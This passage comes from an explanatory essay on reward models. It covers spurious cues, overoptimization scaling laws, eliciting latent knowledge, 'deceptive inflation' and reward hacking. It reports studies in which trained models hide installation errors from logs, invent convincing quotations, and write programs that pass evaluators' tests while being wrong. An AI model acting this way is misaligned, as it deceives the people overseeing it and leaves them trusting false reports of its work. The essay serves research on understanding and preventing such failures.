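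Oprea and Bâra gave their reward models four extra measurements of each reply: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely its meaning matched the prompt. The best model's score rose to 0.84. Each measurement had a weak effect by itself, but their interactions influenced the predicted preferences. A network that reads a reply could in principle work out its length, so the improvement suggests that the original models had missed some fairly simple regularities in people's choices. Some of these regularities are legitimate, because a relevant reply is usually better than an irrelevant one, but predicting the raters' choices more accurately cannot show which regularities the designers would endorse.

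Rewriting replies tests a suspected cue more directly. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose features that explain why a reward model scored one reply above another. They then added each proposed feature to the lower-scoring reply and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the feature affects the score, adding it should raise the score and removing it should lower the score. Across three reward models, the best explainer's proposals passed both tests between 41% and 48% of the time. Proposals from GPT-4o, which was not trained for the task, passed both 35% to 38% of the time.

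So more than half of the best explainer's plausible explanations of a reward model's preference failed at least one test. Clumsy rewriting, rather than a wrong explanation, may have caused some of these failures. Still, a developer who reads two replies and guesses why one scored higher has reason to distrust the guess. The explanations that passed helped identify cues unrelated to quality, and He and colleagues used them to build new training pairs in which the worse reply contained the cue.

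In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to references to identity groups, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". They suggest that training for harmlessness might be responsible. If such words appear mostly in abusive replies that raters reject, a reward model can reduce its loss by penalising the words themselves. A rater who rejects an insult isn't objecting to the group it names, but the training data includes only the rater's choice, not the reason for it.

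### What the base model contributes

A reward model's scores can depend on the language model it was built from when the preference data don't determine them. The 2025 study included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. For the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

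In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues measured this difference with word lists from psychology. Words for "agency" concern individual goals and achievement, such as "success", "skills" and "capability". Words for "communion" concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The team tested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing.

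The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a moderate difference with a lot of overlap. The difference was clearer among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most if a policy is trained to score well. Of the ten highest-scoring tokens in a Gemma-based model, an average of five were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

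The same difference was present before anyone trained a reward model. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 nouns as answers. They found the pattern both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the versions with pretraining alone. They also used the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. Taking logarithms of π = π_base · exp(β · r) / Z and rearranging gives

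r(x, y) = (1/β) · (log π(y | x) − log π_base(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

The formula lets researchers treat any two language models as the "before" and "after" of imaginary reward training, and calculate which reward would have turned one into the other. Tokens that neither model would ever produce can make the raw difference very large, so the team weighted it by the tokens' average probability in the two models. On this weighted measure, the reward that would turn the small Gemma model into the small Llama model was highest for "Freedom", lowest for a formatting mark and second lowest for "Love". In 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, "Freedom" always scored above "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

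The team trained its own reward models from both Llama and Gemma bases, using the same data and settings, to find out whether preference data could remove the difference. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Larger datasets reduced it more, and with roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs it largely disappeared. The pairs came from one of two datasets, and the choice of dataset made little difference.

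That threshold applies to one pair of small base models and one dimension of value. Reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 preferences. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based model from another team showed a striking gap even after more than 630,000. That team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences too.

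"Love" and "Freedom" are both reasonable answers, so this is a poor example of a reward model being wrong. It does show that people's recorded choices do not fully determine what a reward model prefers. Two teams could follow the same procedure with the same data and still train their policies towards different values. The KL penalty cannot correct this because it only holds each policy close to its own base model.

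### Scores for outputs that nobody compared

In 2025, Christian and colleagues scored every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Most were strange answers, such as fragments of words, pieces of code, emoji, blank space and control tokens. Raters would hardly ever have seen such replies.

Many of the extreme scores made sense. One small Gemma-based model gave variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" scores of a little over 4, and gave "killers" and "ransomware" scores below −9. But "pathologist" was also among the lowest-scoring words. Reward models also overvalued common tokens compared with rare ones. The same qualitative patterns appeared when the team searched automatically for replies of several tokens with very high or very low scores.

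A reward model's scores for unfamiliar outputs are mostly not random. The network extends associations that worked on its training data, and the resulting scores are often sensible, but nobody has checked that the associations hold for those outputs. Language models acting as judges have the same weakness, which Zheng and colleagues exploited with their null models. Replies like the null models' are rare among ordinary outputs, so a judge's good agreement with people on ordinary outputs is little evidence that it will score such replies correctly.

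Image classifiers have a well-known version of this problem. Researchers can make a classifier confidently mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They call such images adversarial examples. The errors might seem to come from meaningless irregularities in how the network scores those images, which Doomimir calls "weird squiggles".

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples often exploit features that predict the label. In one experiment, they altered images until a classifier assigned them to the wrong class, for example classifying a dog as a cat. They labelled the altered images with the wrong class and trained a new network on them. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled, yet the new network classified unaltered images far better than chance. It could only have learned this from the faint patterns they had added,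 so those patterns must also carry information about real cats.

Given this result, a reward model that overvalues some faint feature of style may have found a real pattern in people's choices, even though nobody would think of that feature as a reason. Simplicia finds this encouraging, because a fault with an identifiable cause should be easier to train away than one the method inevitably produces. But if the feature does help predict people's choices, selecting reward models for accuracy on ordinary data will favour keeping it.

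### Predicting the label or modelling the thing labelled

The gap between people's verdicts and the truth would matter less if a network trained on those verdicts learned to judge what is true rather than what people would say. In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasted two systems for labelling videos. One predicts which label a person would give, while the other models what is in the video and finds the description that fits, roughly as a person's brain does. If a video contains only the written words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", the first system may label it "apple" if it predicts that the offer would work on a person, while the second will report no apple.

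*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, develops the contrast. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen there. A second component, the reporter, has access to the system's internal model of the vault and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they can work out the answer from the camera footage. Then a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera.

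A reporter that works as a *direct translator* reads from the internal model that the diamond is gone, and answers no. A reporter that works as a *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the camera's picture, and answers yes. In every training case the person's conclusion was correct, so the two reporters gave the same answers and had the same loss. Collecting more cases of that kind would not distinguish them.

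*a problem and three ideas* describes a similar problem, in which a model answers questions about what happens after a video clip. People write the training answers. The intended model has a world model and a part that translates between the world model and ordinary language. If the world model is good enough to predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, the hope is that the whole system will mention the blackmail when asked.

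Mistakes in the training answers favour the wrong solution, the human simulator. Suppose that people misjudge 2% of the training cases in a consistent way. The human simulator reproduces those mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator gives the true answer in those cases and so has a higher loss. Removing the mistakes only makes the two fit the labels equally well again, and the result then depends on which one gradient descent reaches more readily. Christiano suggested in 2015 that a search for short programs would tend to find the predictor of people, and a search for small circuits would tend to find the model of what people are judging. Nobody knows how well either kind of search describes the training of a large network.

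An ordinary reward model has the human simulator's job by design, because its loss asks only how well it predicts people's choices. It need not contain anything like a simulated person. A collection of cues that predicts raters well enough will earn the same low loss, and the models that Oprea and Bâra tested were still some way from predicting raters well. Nor does it need a goal. It returns a number and stops. (Whether a policy could come to contain a similar model of its evaluator and use it to choose its outputs is a separate matter.)

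Experiments can partly show how a reward model behaves where people cannot judge. *GENIES* (2023) assembled 69 distribution shifts, in which the test data differ in kind from the training data, to study how oversight learned in areas where people can judge carries over to areas where they cannot. ChatGPT wrote most of the datasets in whole or in part. Researchers must already know the correct answers to the examples in such tests, so the tests can only stand in for cases that nobody can check.

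### Random noise and systematic error

Simplicia asks why biased human ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance, given that neural networks tolerate a huge amount of mislabelled data. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits well from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one.

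The digit result is possible because the correct label is still the most common one on average. If each image appears once with its correct label and twenty times with a label drawn at random from the ten digits, the correct label appears an average of three times in 21, and each other label twice. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these frequencies, which are 14% for the correct digit and just under 10% for each of the others. The network's top answer is then correct, even though it has a low probability.

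Paired comparisons behave the same way. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, and a software fault then reverses 30% of the recorded choices at random. The right answer is still the recorded choice 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Its lead in fitted reward falls from 2.20 to 0.66, but with enough data the reward model will still score it higher.

Davis's dialogue stops before Doomimir answers the point about noise. A commenter gives what he calls the standard reply, from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A network can learn a regular error like any other regularity, and the better it predicts the ratings, the more closely it will reproduce the error.

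If 60% of raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer 0.41 higher. More data will not change that. Recording the majority choice of several raters makes the problem worse because, although it removes independent mistakes, it makes shared ones look certain. A majority of five raters picks the wrong answer 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time.

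The digit experiments also included biased noise, which favoured particular wrong labels. The networks did well as long as the correct label was even slightly more common than any wrong one. When the most common wrong label became equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, as expected when two labels are equally supported. In the comments, one side concluded that a network will learn the wrong label wherever people choose it most often. The other replied that if networks readily adopted any regular error, a frequent, easily described one should have done more than the slight harm it did before it became as common as the correct label. Both descriptions fit the data, but the two sides were addressing different questions, because Yudkowsky's argument is about cases where a wrong label is more common than the right one, and the experiments never tested such a case.

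Some kinds of noise do more damage than others even without a biased majority. *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (2022) reports that dialogue models are quite robust to common label errors but do worse with noise specific to dialogue. A result about one kind of noise therefore doesn't settle what another kind will do.

OpenAI's experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation come closer to the case in dispute. The researchers trained a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, then scored the stronger model against correct answers. The weaker model's errors had patterns that the stronger model could learn. One commenter made a rough estimate from the graphs for a language task. About 60% of the weaker model's labels were correct, and the stronger model agreed with about 90% of the correct labels and about 70% of the incorrect ones. The stronger model was therefore wrong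 in roughly 6% of all cases because it disagreed with a correct label (10% of 60%) and in 28% because it copied an incorrect one (70% of 40%).

On these figures, the student was right 66% of the time, more often than its teacher, and more than four fifths of its errors were copied from the teacher. The commenter thought this supported the pessimist. His opponent pointed out that in the same graphs, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes. A student that had only learned to imitate its teacher should have copied more of them as it got larger.

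Simplicia's evidence shows that careless or inconsistent raters are a manageable problem, and that a network can do better than the labels it learned from. It doesn't cover questions on which most raters make the same mistake, and for those Yudkowsky's reply is sound. But he also concludes that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them. That conclusion requires further premises about how powerful the system is and how hard it optimises, which don't follow from label errors alone.

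Simplicia also appeals to networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A network trained on only some of the possible sums can find a method that solves the rest. Researchers have found at least two such methods, depending on the architecture, and both place the numbers around a circle. She takes these results as evidence that data can determine an intended function despite the vast number of alternatives. It makes no difference which of the two methods a network learns, because they give the same answer to every sum, but the human simulator and the direct translator agree only where people judge correctly.

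Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding answers that seem right but are wrong. Raters may reward a widely believed falsehood, or an answer full of detailed citations that they have no time to check. If the same kind of rater marks the final test, the reward model will pass it, because those raters are likely to make the same mistakes.

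## How does the gap grow as outputs are optimised harder?

A reward model can score an output wrongly because it learned from too few comparisons, which separates the training reward R^train from the human reward R^human. It can also do so because the people who made the comparisons misjudge outputs of that kind, which separates R^human from R*, the score an output deserves. More comparisons from the same people reduce the error from limited data but not the error from their misjudgments, which can become easier for a policy to exploit as a result.

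Harder optimisation can widen both gaps. The effect of limited data is easier to measure, because an experiment can replace the people with a program.

### A large reward model in place of people

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, but it doesn't predict how soon this happens or how bad it gets. To find out, researchers need the true reward of a policy's outputs at many stages of optimisation, and collecting that many human judgements costs too much.

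Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion weights as the truth, which they called the gold reward. They marked the answer with the higher gold score as the better one in each of 100,000 pairs, and used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

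The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Researchers call the falling stage overoptimisation. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

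R is the improvement over the original policy's average, so it starts at zero. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation improves the outputs, and β describes how strongly further optimisation undoes the improvement.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the return to the starting level comes about 2.7 times as far out. (The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

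Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. Here is the curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, with a proxy reward that rises by 1.2 for each unit of d:

| Answers drawn (n) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.16 | 2.63 |

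The gold reward hardly changes between 100 and 60,000 draws, but the gap more than doubles. If the proxy reward rises in a straight line with slope γ, the gap is (γ − α)d + βd². This gap grows from the first step, well before overoptimisation begins. Real proxy rewards follow a straight line only roughly, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for them.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

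The same value of d represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for a given improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. At equal proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Larger proxy reward models lost less to overoptimisation, mainly because β was smaller. Extra data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

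The gap was nearly the same for the only two policy sizes compared, versions of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Gao and colleagues considered these models too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that the curves might not hold for a policy that could.

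### Two reasons why the gold reward falls behind

Even among familiar outputs, picking those with high scores selects partly for quality and partly for scoring errors in their favour. The real improvement is therefore smaller than the rise in score, though the outputs don't necessarily get worse. Gao and colleagues link this shortfall to the difference between the proxy reward's slope and α.

They attribute the fall, and most of β, to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores may score a 3,000-word answer above a 300-word one, even though its training data included no comparisons of answers that long and the extra words add nothing. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

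If this explanation is right, fresh comparisons should help more than their number alone suggests, because they cover the outputs the policy now produces. Developers could divide the optimisation into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage covers d/k and the total gold reward becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). Fresh data therefore adds βd log k but leaves the αd term unchanged. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages.

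Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on recorded preferences. The experiments used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

### What ten times more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

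√min{log M, K}

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If K is smaller, the data could support more optimisation than the policy has used. If log M is smaller, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. The budget should therefore grow in step with log M.

Their proof assumes that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. It has one argument for each limit:

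- **The divergence budget.** Good answers are rare under a bell curve, so a policy that gives them more probability must move away from the original. Raising average quality by z standard deviations costs at least z²/2 units of KL divergence. A budget of K therefore buys at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good the data.
- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no improvement on average. Even a perfect choice among 2M answers gives only the best of 2M draws from a bell curve, which is on average at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean.

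These arguments set a ceiling, and Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to it. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses the M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. For large budgets, choosing the best available answer from this ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The same rate holds with noisy comparisons, because the number of comparisons an answer wins still indicates its rank.

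The team then tested the dependence on M. The gold reward came from a reward model with 70 billion weights, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, the team found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. They also tried giving more weight to high-scoring answers, as the optimum under a KL penalty does.

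A curve of the form a + b√log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward with noise-free comparisons, and about 95% to 96% when noise reversed about a third of the preferences. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. A plain log M curve fitted nearly as well as the √log M curve, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy data. The two logarithmic curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root.

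If a developer with 30,000 comparisons collects ten times as many, log M rises from 10.3 to 12.6 and its square root from 3.21 to 3.55, so the achievable improvement rises by about 11%. Doubling the improvement would require log M to be four times as large, or about 8 × 10^17 comparisons. These figures illustrate the theoretical law and are not measurements, since the fitted curves also have a constant term. The extra data also supports harder optimisation. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so if the KL divergence allowed rises by the same amount as log M, n can also grow tenfold.

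Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered a thousand. Adding more comparisons on the same prompts instead might have had a different effect.

In both sets of experiments, the gold standard is a model. If an output exploits a flaw that the gold model and the proxy share, it counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may have much in common, and that their setup leaves out mismatches between the recorded verdicts and what people want. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but cannot show how accurate the gold model is.

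### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training would favour if developers could collect unlimited comparisons and fit them perfectly, but evaluators saw only part of what the policy did. For example, an AI assistant might run hundreds of commands while the evaluator reads a short log.

Let s be everything that happened, and let G(s) be its true value. The evaluator sees only an observation o and forms a belief about what might have led to it. They then value o at the average of G over those possibilities, weighted by that belief. Lang and colleagues call this average G_obs and assume that evaluators choose between observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to G_obs. Developers use the same formula to fit reward models.

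If what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, then with infinite data the reward model learns G_obs up to a constant. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest average G_obs (J_obs), whereas developers want the one with the highest average G (J). More comparisons only make the estimate of G_obs more accurate.

One of their examples is an agent that has to install a piece of software called CUDA. It can run the installer normally, run it with error messages hidden, or skip the installation. Suppose that the installer works half the time and that a successful installation is worth 10. A failure with a visible error is worth −6, a hidden failure −8, and skipping 0. A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the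 step, so they value silence at −0.8. (The payoffs are invented.)

| What the agent does | True average (J) | Average the evaluator assigns (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, errors visible | 2 | 2 |
| Installs, errors hidden | 1 | 4.6 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.8 |

Training on the evaluator's verdicts favours hiding errors unless the evaluator attributes a log that shows no errors to a hidden failure more than 75% of the time. A reward model trained on few comparisons might not learn the advantage of such a log, but an accurate one will.

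Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it relative to another policy if both its average overestimation error and its J_obs are higher. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero where it doesn't. The definition requires no intention to deceive, so a network that had learned to add the command that hides errors would meet it.

An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose the agent is installing another package, and the installation always succeeds but normally leaves no message. A normal installation is worth 10 to the user. The agent can also print a long report proving that it installed the package, but the user dislikes reading these reports, so that result is worth 8. If the evaluator believes that silence means success only 30% of the time, and that otherwise the agent did nothing, they value silence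 at 3. Training then favours the long report, and the user loses 2 points each time.

This is *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces the average underestimation error but has a lower true value J. The evaluator is better informed, but the information isn't worth the loss in true value. A more trusting evaluator, who believes that silence means success 90% of the time, values silence at 9 even when the agent has installed nothing. In a simulation of a similar case, where the installation could also fail, the trained agent skipped the installation.

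Suppose the policy that training favours is best by J_obs but not by J, while the truly best policy is best by J but not by J_obs. Lang and colleagues proved that if observations are deterministic, as above, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one.

For any policy, J_obs − J equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The policy that training favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both.

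Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators average over everything that might have happened. They regard this as optimistic, since real evaluators don't calculate such averages and their judgements are likely to add further errors. Even knowing exactly what evaluators believe would not always be enough to work out what they value. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent hid errors, so no number of comparisons between logs can show how the evaluator values each case separately.

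### When errors do no harm

A constant error is harmless because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. An error that varies between answers can also be harmless on average, depending on how often very large errors occur.

Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score adds an error unrelated to quality. If the error follows the same bell curve, a formula from Gao and colleagues implies that outputs with score s have an average true quality of s/2. Best-of-n then keeps improving the outputs as n increases, but the gap also keeps growing. The table adds two kinds of error for which large values are more common, with probability densities proportional to e^(−|z|) and 1/(1 + z²), where z is the error.

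| Score | True quality, bell-curve error | True quality, e^(−\|z\|) error | True quality, 1/(1 + z²) error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Statisticians call the error in the last column heavy-tailed. An output with true quality 10 is so rare that a score of 10 almost always comes from an ordinary output with a very large error. Selecting for higher scores improves the outputs at first, then brings them back towards the average. These errors have no pattern, so the decline doesn't come from the policy finding a systematic weakness in the reward model. Heavy-tailed error can therefore also produce a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues observed, though they attributed theirs mainly to unfamiliar outputs.

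Errors can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studied which outputs gain probability under policy-gradient training. Suppose the best answer to a prompt is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy initially gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20%. The average reward is −0.62, so the push on the best answer is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, while the push on the mediocre one is 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28. Training therefore shifts most of the probability to the mediocre answer. Once the average is close to 0.8, the best answer has only a small advantage and an even smaller probability, so progress nearly stops.

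If a faulty reward model scores the mediocre answer −1, the best answer is the only one with an above-average score, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, exact gradients and no built-in similarity between answers.

A similar effect appeared when a small language model was trained to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for following each one could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both, though in some cases half marks worked better.

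Other errors make little difference. An answer that scores below the current average generally loses probability, so it rarely matters how far below the average it is. Errors on very improbable answers also have little effect in a short training run, but they can become harmful in a longer one. In the proof, the starting probability below which these errors are harmless shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

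So whether an error does harm depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Developers usually judge reward models by how often they rank pairs of answers correctly, which treats all mistakes alike. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and tried measures that ignored mistakes unlikely to do harm. These measures usually predicted a language model's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

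### How restrictive a safe proxy is

Developers would prefer a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the condition such a proxy must meet. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies where one scores strictly higher on the proxy and the other scores strictly higher on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, they are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

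In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for the 1 point it could lose by not cleaning the kitchen.

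That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time. Another always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 50% of the time. Their proxy values are 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current step. They considered all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable over this set, then either one of them gives every policy the same value, or they rank all policies identically. The result holds for any set that contains some policy together with all small variations of it, so it still applies when only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies are kept. But for a finite set of policies that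 don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

A language model assigns probabilities, so the finite case gives little reassurance about it. But a real network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts and can represent only a small part of the set of all policies, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it either. More importantly, a proxy is hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even though training may never come near that pair. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as an excellent policy that training would never find because its proxy score is low. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They cite experiments in which other researchers built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

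*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict standard. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's outputs, and counts an optimised policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, overoptimisation begins at d = α/2β, but reward hacking begins only at α/β. Between those points, further optimisation makes the outputs worse, but they are still better than the base policy's.

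How far the true reward could fall beyond that point is more speculative. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a very capable system maximising a fixed reward for outcomes would tend to do much worse than one acting at random, because it would be competent enough to bring about extreme outcomes that the reward overrates. Avoiding this by improving the reward would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Their agent knows its environment and always finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, which goes far beyond choosing the best of 60,000 answers. If the agent's capabilities are limited to the right degree, the same flawed reward leads to good outcomes.

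## Do trained models convince people and graders of work that is wrong or unfinished?

The scaling experiments used a model as the judge of true quality, so they could not show whether people would also approve of the flawed outputs. Testing this requires human judges and tasks whose correct answers the researchers already know.

### An experiment with human judges

Wen and colleagues used two such tasks. In the first, from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already settled which answers were correct. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems, each with about 34 unit tests that run a program on a given input and check the result. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

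The team started with two 7-billion-weight models, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. It trained both on worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. For the questions, a task-specific reward model predicted people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and a general one was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. It chose this reward because people in a pilot study had judged programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward matched people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people matched one another (0.63), and better than the full set of tests did (0.49).

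Thirty-five freelancers then judged answers, and ten university students with Python experience judged programs. Each task had 250 questions, and the evaluators saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. The freelancers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident it was correct.

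| Training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved with any of the three rewards. The last column covers only problems that both versions of a model got wrong, so it compares them on the same problems. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

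If we assume that correctness did not change, we can also work out from the first two columns which outputs gained approval. Every extra approval raises the approval rate, but it raises the error rate if the output is wrong and lowers it if the output is right. Approvals of wrong outputs therefore rose by half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. For programs this comes to about 14.3 points, which is the entire rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approvals of right ones fell by 4.8, so the freelancers had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

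Less effort cannot explain why the evaluators made more errors after the model was trained. The freelancers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the reward used to train the model, made more errors when judging the trained model's work.

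The graders' comments suggest how training changed the models' work. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version invented more convincing quotations and statistics and defended one answer throughout. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up reading it and relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

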